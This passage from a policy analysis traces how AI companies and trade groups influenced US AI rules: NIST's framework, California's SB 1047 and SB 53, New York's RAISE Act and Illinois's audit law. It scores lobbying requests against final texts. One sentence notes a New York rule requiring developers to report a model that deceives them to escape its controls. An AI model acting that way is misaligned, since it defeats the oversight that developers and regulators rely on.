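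Many organisations, including Google, also wanted a national approach to data privacy. IAPP found frequent calls for a comprehensive privacy law that would override state laws. The administration did not propose such a law in the plan.

Some companies wanted more regulation than the plan offered. IBM asked for definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses of AI, and for disclosure of when companies use AI and how they train it, but the plan included none of these. According to IAPP, even organisations that shared the administration's enthusiasm for rapid development saw some need for protections in high-risk uses.

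The administration also added a condition that few organisations had requested. It told agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This could burden AI companies, which would have to satisfy officials about their models' politics before selling to them.

### The order to revise NIST's framework

The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. There is little sign that industry wanted this. Neither IAPP nor American Action Forum describes a commenter who asked for these deletions, though a few of the 10,068 may have. IAPP found that many organisations considered the framework a workable standard and wanted to keep it. Some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator.

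Large companies were among NIST's supporters. Conference slides by Schlenoff quote Microsoft and PepsiCo praising its work in their responses to the RFI. Because the slides present favourable quotations, they cannot show what most companies thought, but they are consistent with IAPP's account.

The size of the revision depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. NIST could delete only a few terms, or it could also change passages like those in the summary of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) about harm to the environment and "inequitable outcomes". One sentence in those passages closely follows wording from the unnamed commenter on the second draft, so NIST could remove text that industry may have helped to write.

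NIST had not published the revision by early December 2026. In March it listed a revised framework as future work, and its main page for the framework describes the revision as under way. In April it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, but this is a companion document, not the revision.

NIST also had not opened a draft of the revision to public comment. It had invited comments on version 1.0 several times, and it may still consult the public before finishing the revision. But the administration chose the deletions in advance, so commenters would have less room to argue about them than they had in 2022.

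NIST has continued its other AI work while the framework revision has been delayed. It received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. From August to October 2026, it also took comments on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing and evaluating AI (NIST, 2026). Other work ordered in the plan has moved faster than the revision. More than 400 people attended a May workshop on responding to AI incidents, and NIST published the findings in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

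### The later request about rules that hinder AI

The plan also led to another consultation. In September 2025, OSTP asked the public to identify federal laws, rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, with responses due by 27 October. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes five kinds of barrier:

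- rules that assume a human does the work but could be applied more flexibly
- laws that cannot accommodate AI without being rewritten
- unclear rules
- direct restrictions on AI
- organisational problems, such as staff who do not know what flexibility the law gives them

One of OSTP's examples is medical device rules, which regulators designed for human clinicians and for devices that change in separate updates. Those rules may not suit a diagnostic tool that updates continuously. OSTP asked commenters to cite the exact rule and suggest a remedy, such as a waiver or clearer guidance.

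That detail could make influence easier to trace than it was for the Action Plan. If a company names a rule and an agency later amends it, researchers can at least compare the amendment with the request. But OSTP's questions favoured people who wanted fewer rules. It acknowledged that AI's benefits could not come from "complete de-regulation", yet it did not ask which protections worked well or where new ones were needed.

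This framing affected the responses. Americans for Prosperity (2025), which campaigns for limited government, agreed that outdated rules could delay useful AI tools. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research centre, argued that existing laws already deal with most harms from AI because they apply to any technology. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the premise that existing laws are a hindrance, calling them "a necessary protection" for people affected by AI.

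It is hard to identify any federal rule that the administration has changed because of these responses. OSTP told commenters in advance that it would not reply to them individually. In spring 2026, OSTP and NIST organised online roundtables on barriers to AI in healthcare, finance and education. The roundtables covered a similar subject to the RFI, but NIST linked them to a different instruction in the plan, so they are not clear evidence that the RFI had an effect.

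### How much can the plan reveal about the comments?

The letters and the plan may match partly because the government influenced the companies. Trump had stated the administration's goals in his order, so companies had good reason to present their requests as ways to achieve them. OpenAI, for example, focused heavily on competition with China. Under a different president, companies might have made the same requests with different arguments, or asked for something else.

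The administration also helped industry in ways that commenters had not emphasised. It called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and of the agency's past orders and settlements, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". IAPP found the proposal to reopen settled cases surprising. If officials offered this without much prompting, the comments may not be the reason they chose other policies that companies liked.

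The people who wrote the plan had their own opinions too. Ball, its main staff drafter, had published proposals for governing AI before he joined the administration.

Comments may still have changed details within the direction Trump had set. The White House did not publish a draft, so researchers would need internal drafts and memos from February to July 2025 to check this. The passages on open-weight models would be a good place to start, since companies disagreed about these models and the executive order's goal could have supported either side.

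## Which company requests entered California's frontier-model bills?

Anthropic got about half of the changes it requested to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most advanced AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 after legislators removed independent audits and narrowed other provisions, partly to satisfy trade groups. Unlike the AI Action Plan, both bills went through several public versions, so anyone can date most changes and compare them with the letters companies had sent by then.

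### SB 1047 before the summer amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

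Besides safety plans, the bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity and purposes of customers who could train such a model. Those companies and AI developers would have had to publish uniform price lists. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, or 30% for repeat violations.

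The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Committee staff defended it as "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

### Scoring Anthropic's letter

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made the changes it listed. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state might enforce the wrong measures. Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish safety plans but let them choose the contents. Under its proposal, the state could punish a company for lying about its plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

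Anthropic presented six main changes and gave nine examples of what it called minor ones. Because the company made this division itself, a researcher scoring the requests does not have to guess which mattered most to it. The table scores all 15 from 0 (unmet) to 1 (met), as before. The outcomes come from the final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and from Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

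| Request | Type | Final bill | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Main | Large fines only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders possible earlier | 0.5 |
| Make the quality of a safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Main | Included | 1 |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Main | Abolished | 1 |
| Drop uniform pricing | Main | Dropped | 1 |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Main | Kept | 0 |
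| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the plan | Main | Much wider protection | 0 |
| Expect less precise and repeatable testing | Minor | Specific tests recorded before release, not before training, but still replicable | 0.5 |
| Let outsiders test a model before the required assessment | Minor | Exemption for "reasonable evaluation" | 1 |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Minor | Removed | 1 |
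| Exclude military operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | Minor | Neither change | 0 |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Minor | Published, with a copy to the attorney general | 0.5 |
| Remove whistleblower duties that involve contractors | Minor | Lighter duties | 0.5 |
| Treat a modified model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Minor | $10 million only | 0.5 |
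| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | Minor | No mention of either | 0.5 |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports | Minor | 72 hours | 0 |

The marks add up to 8 out of 15, or 53%. If each main request counts three times as much as a minor one, the score is 15 out of 27, or 56%. The weighting makes little difference because Anthropic did about equally well on both kinds of request.

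Some of the marks are debatable. The final bill abolished the Frontier Model Division but moved several of its powers to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, and kept a board to oversee them. If abolishing the Division counts as only half a success, both scores fall to 50%. The $10 million threshold for modified models is also less generous than Anthropic's version, which would have set it at $100 million for an original model that cost $1 billion.

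Anthropic reached a similar result. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It listed customer checks, short reporting deadlines and broad whistleblower protections as remaining problems, and all three score zero in the table.

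### Amendments that made SB 1047 stricter

The bill also changed in ways Anthropic did not want. The June version required audits by outside firms from 2028. The final version required them from January 2026 and made developers publish the results, with redactions. The Government Operations Agency would also write binding rules for auditors, whereas the Frontier Model Division could only have issued guidance. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face fines.

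These additions worried Anthropic because auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty to take reasonable care. An agency that controlled how auditors worked might therefore influence how companies built their models, which Anthropic had hoped to prevent by abolishing the Division.

Wiener also narrowed an exemption for harm caused by public information, so that it covered only information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin gave the example of a model that assembled obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. Under the narrower exemption, the developer could be held responsible even if an expert might have found the same papers.

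### Did the letter cause the changes?

Two changes seem especially likely to have come from Anthropic. The company had asked that "the quality of the company's SSP" (safety and security protocol) count in judging whether a developer took reasonable care. The final bill lists "The quality of a developer's safety and security protocol" first among four factors in that judgment. Its $10 million figure for modified models also matches Anthropic's number. Neither provision was in the version of the bill that staff described in June.

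The timing is also consistent with Anthropic having influenced the amendments. The bill left the Appropriations Committee with them about three weeks after Anthropic wrote to the committee's chair. Anthropic had promised to support the bill if legislators accepted every change it requested, which gave Wiener a practical reason to accept some of them.

Other changes had wider backing. Calvin wrote that uniform pricing was dropped after feedback from both startups and larger companies, and that the Division was cut because stakeholders worried about the overhead. Wiener had also promised the privacy committee in June to keep working on enforcement and whistleblower rules, so he might have softened some of these provisions without hearing from Anthropic.

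### The opponents and the veto

Many companies and investors wanted no bill. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress warned that liability would hurt small developers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, which Transformer calls misleading. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and Meta objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models.

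Wiener made concessions on open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model would have no duties under the bill. The original developer would not be responsible for harm that its model had not materially helped to cause. These changes did not win over the main opponents. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted 165 opponents on the industry side.

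The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The veto gave any company that wanted no law the outcome it wanted, and Anthropic's amendments never took effect.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 partly matched those of its industry opponents. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. CalChamber later described its position on the bill in similar terms, saying that a model's size is a poor measure of its risk.

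But Newsom rejected other arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might need to act alone if Congress did not. He gave OpenAI the veto it wanted but disagreed with its argument for leaving the subject to Washington. Transformer writes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". The industry did pressure him, but the veto message cannot show whether that changed his decision.

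### The expert report and the first version of SB 53

Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose more about their models and safety practices, and outsiders should be able to check them. It also supported whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

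The working group did not endorse any bill. It took feedback on a draft released that March, and the reviewers it names came mostly from universities and research centres. Some of the feedback concerned audits. The report noted that few mature evaluators or standards existed, but named no commenters in that passage.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and after the report came out, he amended the bill to include parts of the report. The amended bill would require large developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and to disclose serious incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it neither banned the release of dangerous models nor created a new agency to supervise developers.

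The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter on 16 July. Its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains the amendments Wiener had accepted. Under them, independent auditors would check each year, starting in 2030, whether companies had followed their own safety plans. Staff acknowledged that there were too few auditors and chose the late date to give the market time to grow. They compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from technology companies.

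One July amendment has an unusually clear link to a company. The committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and staff wrote that Anthropic had used this figure in its proposal for transparency rules. Anthropic published the proposal on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. The figure reached the committee through a public policy document, so a search of comment letters alone might miss it.

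### What changed by September

Legislators rewrote much of the bill in late August and early September. Transformer reported that they removed the audit requirements and raised the revenue threshold in the last week of August. They amended the bill again on 5 September. The table compares the version the committee approved in July with the law.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
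| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Developers of frontier models below that line | No publication duties | A short report on each model |
| Top fine for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Top fine for an unknowing violation that endangers nobody | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | $1 million, depending on severity |
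| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The same |

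Cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million helped companies less than it appears, because the $10 million fine applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. Under the July version, a company that unknowingly published a document late faced a fine of at most $10,000 and could avoid a first fine by correcting the mistake. The final law has a single ceiling of $1 million and no period for corrections. Trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million, although the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

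The final law kept some of the July additions, including the committee's change to the threshold for a catastrophe, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also kept the 24-hour deadline and required large developers to disclose how they decide that a model has become dangerous.

San Francisco Public Press criticises the whistleblower changes most strongly. Its comparison with other industries lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. This is an overstatement, because an employee responsible for safety can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The news organisation is right that the final law protects far fewer people than the July version did. Outside testers working under contract, for example, lost their protection.

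### How trade groups scored

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) were listed as "oppose unless amended" in both July and September. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright both times. Anthropic was listed on neither side in July but supported the bill in September. By then the list of opponents had grown, even though the bill was weaker. A trade group can keep opposing a bill after winning many concessions, so these positions don't reliably show who gained.

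The letters are better evidence. In July, CalChamber and its allies sent a detailed letter about the bill as it stood before the committee amended it. The table sorts 14 of the letter's requests by their outcome in the final law.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Met | Define frontier models and cover only those; end the attorney general's power to redefine the law's scope; merge overlapping definitions of risk; require less detailed disclosure; let existing model documentation serve as the required report; leave contractors out of the definition of "employee" |
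| Partly met | Exempt several kinds of harm; punish only intentional false statements; allow more flexibility in incident reports |
| Unmet | Base coverage on risk instead of size; separate the duties of original developers from those of companies that modify their models; permit wider redactions; allow 60 days to correct violations; punish only material failures |

The coalition scored 7.5 out of 14, or about 54%. That is close to Anthropic's score on SB 1047 and industry's 55% on the NIST framework, but the similarity means little because the result depends on how a researcher divides the letter into requests, which the coalition did not rank.

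One partial success is specific enough to suggest influence. The coalition proposed removing six subjects from the definition of catastrophic risk. The final law exempts versions of three of them, namely federal operations, publicly available information and harm that a model did not materially contribute to. It still covers the other three, which are cyberattacks, extortion and theft by deception.

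The coalition objected to calling contractors "employees" because it feared the term could cause confusion about their legal status. In its letter, it suggested "covered person" instead, so that the law could still protect them. Legislators went further and removed contractors' protection altogether. Under a simple score, this counts as a request met, although the coalition had not proposed removing the protection.

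Chamber of Progress's objections were less focused. It criticized SB 53 for an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the bill did not contain. SB 1047 did have one, so the group may have reused an argument from the previous year. Legislators could hardly have acted on this objection, and a researcher who scored it as a request without checking the bill would misread the outcome.

### Industry pressure and other explanations

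In their September analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in later amendments "to address opposition concerns". They listed the removal of audits, the lower fines and the change to whistleblower rules among the results. This explanation is better evidence than a match between two texts. But the committee had added the audits in July, so its staff may have been inclined to blame opponents for their removal.

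Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, gave a similar account of the whistleblower rules. He told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders who might reveal confidential information, and he thought their concern had some merit. His account is useful because he supported the bill and had little reason to exaggerate its opponents' success. The change was a win for industry, but groups that wanted broader whistleblower protection, including Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, regretted it.

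The expert report is another possible explanation for the changes legislators made to SB 53 after July, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because the table shows that the new text often moved away from the report's advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the bill did adopt key elements of the report.

| Change after July | Trade groups' position | Working group's position |
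|---|---|---|
| Removing audits | No request in the printed letters | Favoured independent assessment |
| Raising the revenue line | Opposed lines based on a developer's size | Advised against ordinary company-size measures |
| Removing contractors' protection | Wanted a different legal term | Favoured covering contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press |
| Exempting publicly available information | Requested it | Favoured a focus on risks beyond those of earlier technology |
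| Adding basic duties for smaller frontier developers | Wanted coverage to depend on risk | Warned that small developers can build risky models |

The report explains the last two changes at least as well as industry pressure does. It cannot explain the removal of audits, because staff acknowledged that audits fit the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. It also does not explain the higher revenue threshold, though trade groups had not asked for that either.

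CalChamber's letters contain no request about audits because its July letter responded to a version of the bill without them, and they had been removed by the time of its September letter. Companies may have objected to the audits in other letters or in meetings. State costs may also have led to their removal, since the Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state, approved an amended version on 29 August. But developers would have paid for the audits themselves, and staff did not mention cost when they explained the change.

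Newsom's veto message does not explain SB 53's scope well. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue threshold, so the main duties in the September version applied to fewer developers than those in the July version. If legislators had followed the veto message closely, they would have based the law on how people use a model. The message fits better with the decision to drop SB 1047's strict duties and rely on disclosure.

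Wiener's need for Newsom's signature probably explains more, since Newsom had already rejected one bill. At the September hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before the final amendments. Adam Billen of Encode said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", and brought the bill closer to the expert report.

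However, Newsom's preferences and industry's influence are hard to separate, because companies could lobby both him and Wiener. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept certain federal rules or guidance in place of the state's incident reporting rules, provided the federal standards are at least as strict. It offers no such exemption for the European code. Legislators may have been responding to OpenAI, but the exemption is much narrower than the one the company requested.

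Newsom also had reasons to sign a bill that some companies disliked. Transformer cited polls in which most of his Democratic constituents did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and the bill drew on a report he had commissioned. He signed it on 29 September 2025, after the Assembly approved it by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). His office may have asked for a weaker bill because of company lobbying, its own doubts about SB 1047, or both.

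### Requests that succeeded a year late

The four Anthropic requests that scored zero in 2024 would count as failures in a study that ended with SB 1047, but they did much better in SB 53. The new law doesn't require cloud providers to check their customers, and it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. It exempts lawful federal activity and has no catch-all category of harm. Its whistleblower rules are narrower than SB 1047's, though they cover more than false statements and breaches of a company's plan.

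The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the clearest example. Anthropic had argued that a 72-hour limit would distract staff who were handling an incident. Wiener rejected a longer limit in 2024 but included a 15-day limit in SB 53 before the July hearing, so CalChamber's letter cannot have caused it. Anthropic's earlier request is a plausible source, but Wiener could also have taken the figure from elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act, which sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems.

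Yet SB 53 left out what Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, because that would give them a reason to write good plans. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own plan but creates no new liability for the harm itself. The working group had not seriously discussed liability either, according to Transformer.

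In this respect the law is less strict than the one Anthropic had offered to support, so Anthropic's requests cannot explain the omission. Companies that had fought SB 1047 over liability gained more from it, and they may also gain in other states, since New York's governor later proposed much of SB 53's text for her state's law.

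## How did industry positions fare in New York, Illinois and Colorado?

In New York and Colorado, legislators dropped most of the harm-prevention duties that companies had opposed but kept disclosure duties. The governors of both states also wanted changes, so the effect of the companies' requests is hard to isolate. Illinois enacted a law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors every year. Trade groups opposed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

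### New York's RAISE Act before the vote

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended law in March 2026. The table compares the bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with an earlier draft and with the amended law.

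| Provision | Earlier draft | Passed in June 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No separate coverage |
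| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | None |
| Top fines (first violation, later ones) | $10 million, $30 million | The same | $1 million, $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protection before they voted. Some later accounts get this wrong. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, lists both removals among the changes in the 2026 amendment. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also states that New York initially passed an audit requirement. Anyone relying on these accounts would attribute the removals to the governor's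 negotiations, which began months later.

Trade groups had asked legislators to drop the audits. BSA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress were among the signatories of a joint letter in May, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They argued that annual audits and other checks before release would be hardest on small developers. On 9 June, the Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) added that there were not yet enough qualified auditors or agreed standards for them to apply.

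These objections plausibly contributed to the change. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, a policy analysis from that June, reports concerns about the audits' cost and effectiveness. None of the letters mentions whistleblower protection, so they do not explain its removal. Bores's office said it was removed because state labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

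A 3 June letter from CCIA (2025), the computer and communications trade association, matches the changes more closely. CCIA objected to holding developers responsible for harm that others caused with their models. It also objected to a clause that voided contracts shifting liability to users, because open-source licences normally contain such terms.

The bill that passed did not contain the clause on contracts, and it narrowed developers' responsibility for harm caused by others. Under the earlier draft, a developer was responsible if its activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the bill that passed, a developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

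CCIA's letter had complained about "unforeseeable uses" and may have prompted the new test. But foreseeability is a standard idea in negligence law, and the sponsors could have taken it from there. CCIA mainly asked the legislature to hold the bill without a vote, but legislators passed it within days.

Companies also had a chance to shape the bill before it became public. Bores told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that he had given the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing it. Some replied in detail, while Californian venture capital groups declined to propose edits and later campaigned against the bill. A comparison that starts with the first public version would miss any changes the companies secured before then.

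Supporters of the bill wrote 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received, according to a count by San Francisco Public Press. They included AI safety groups, start-ups and some venture capital firms. Legislators passed the bill in June, but the governor made the largest changes to it afterwards.

### Chapter amendments

A governor of New York can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor agrees on these "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders, then signs the original bill. In return, legislators introduce a second bill that makes the changes. Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act, which gave lobbyists six months to make their case to her office.

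The process leaves little public record because the two sides exchange drafts in private. Nobody has to publish those drafts, take comments on them or disclose who suggested a change. The public sees the second bill only after the two sides have agreed on its contents.

The governor also issues a signing memo, but it can be uninformative. In the memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the agreement as "certain clarifications", but the amendment repealed all the RAISE Act's main provisions and replaced them with a text more than twice as long.

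Reporters learned of Hochul's first offer from people who had seen her marked-up copy of the bill. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that she had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with California's SB 53, with minimal changes. Her version removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, capped fines at $1 million and based coverage on revenue.

Legislators then recovered some of what they had lost. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and legislators restored the 72-hour limit. They also required developers to describe their safety measures in "detail" and created a state office to oversee the law. Large developers must help pay for the office, and fines for repeat violations are higher than in Hochul's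 version.

The 72-hour deadline now applies to fewer incidents, which makes it less of a victory than it seems. Under the bill passed in June, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

San Francisco Public Press concludes that companies now report almost nothing until harm has occurred. That is mostly right, but the text published by the New York State Senate also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape its controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

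The revenue threshold excludes some well-funded developers from the main duties. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company thought to be training large models without yet earning revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish short reports and disclose incidents, but the law's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

None of the three trade group letters had asked for a revenue threshold, and associations in California had opposed the one in SB 53. New York probably adopted it because it came with the rest of California's text. San Francisco Public Press found that the wording of the borrowed provisions is about 95% the same as California's. This overlap is evidence of industry influence only to the extent that companies had shaped the California law.

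### Did Hochul give industry more than it asked for?

Lobbyists and donors had access to Hochul while she was considering the bill. In The American Prospect, Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the bill had also held one, co-hosted by Bores, that raised about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

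Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought. In talks with legislators, the group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to that of California's SB 53. Dayen, by contrast, cites a Tech:NYC representative who told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill closer to the California law.

Both reports could be true, since a group can want two laws to be more alike without wanting one to copy the other. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Lapowsky. Her sources were anonymous, and those she quotes disliked the governor's proposal. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the decision to align the law "largely" with California's, which is consistent with either report.

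If Lapowsky's sources were right, a simple preference attainment score would credit Tech:NYC with changes it had not requested, and Hochul would have had another reason for going further than the group asked. She may have wanted the same rules as California, or hoped that a familiar text would survive President Trump's campaign against state AI laws. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that she feared a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising.

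Other companies may also have wanted more than Tech:NYC did. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and start-ups had suggested a text closer to SB 53. Hochul's proposal could therefore exceed Tech:NYC's requests but still give NetChoice and Chamber of Progress less than they wanted, since both had asked for a veto.

Gounardes, who took part in the negotiations, told San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capital firms. He also confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. His account is good evidence that companies lobbied hard during the talks, but not that their lobbying caused Hochul's decision.

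### Who supported Illinois's audit law?

Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require such audits of large AI developers.

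Witness slips are hard to use as evidence of positions on Illinois's SB 315. The sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, first backed a different Senate bill, and senators put the new proposal into SB 315 by amendment, so slips filed before the amendment would concern other texts. Testimony and public statements show positions more clearly and give reasons for them.

| Position on SB 315 | Organisation | Evidence |
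|---|---|---|
| Support | OpenAI | Statement to Capitol News Illinois |
| Support | Anthropic | Testimony to the Senate Executive Committee |
| Oppose | NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress | Reported by the NYU Stern centre |

*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of hearings and private talks involving both AI companies, each of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. OpenAI said it preferred national standards, but that laws like those in California, New York and Illinois were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". Similar laws let a company use much the same safety plan and reports in each state, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to support the bill.

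Anthropic also supported a stricter House bill, which would have made large companies write child protection plans for chatbots and report incidents involving children. Edly-Allen, who had sponsored the Senate version, said she changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Moore does not identify whose they were, but Anthropic is an unlikely source of objections to the child protection rules because it supported the House bill.

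The companies may also have obtained limits on the audit bill, SB 315. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology news site, reports that Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI negotiated amendments. These moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. AnIntent, a blog, reports that OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability for catastrophes. If both accounts are right, OpenAI accepted audits in a bill that did not create the liability it was more concerned about. Neither source is strong, and the amendments do not show which party wanted which change.

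### Why did audits survive in Illinois?

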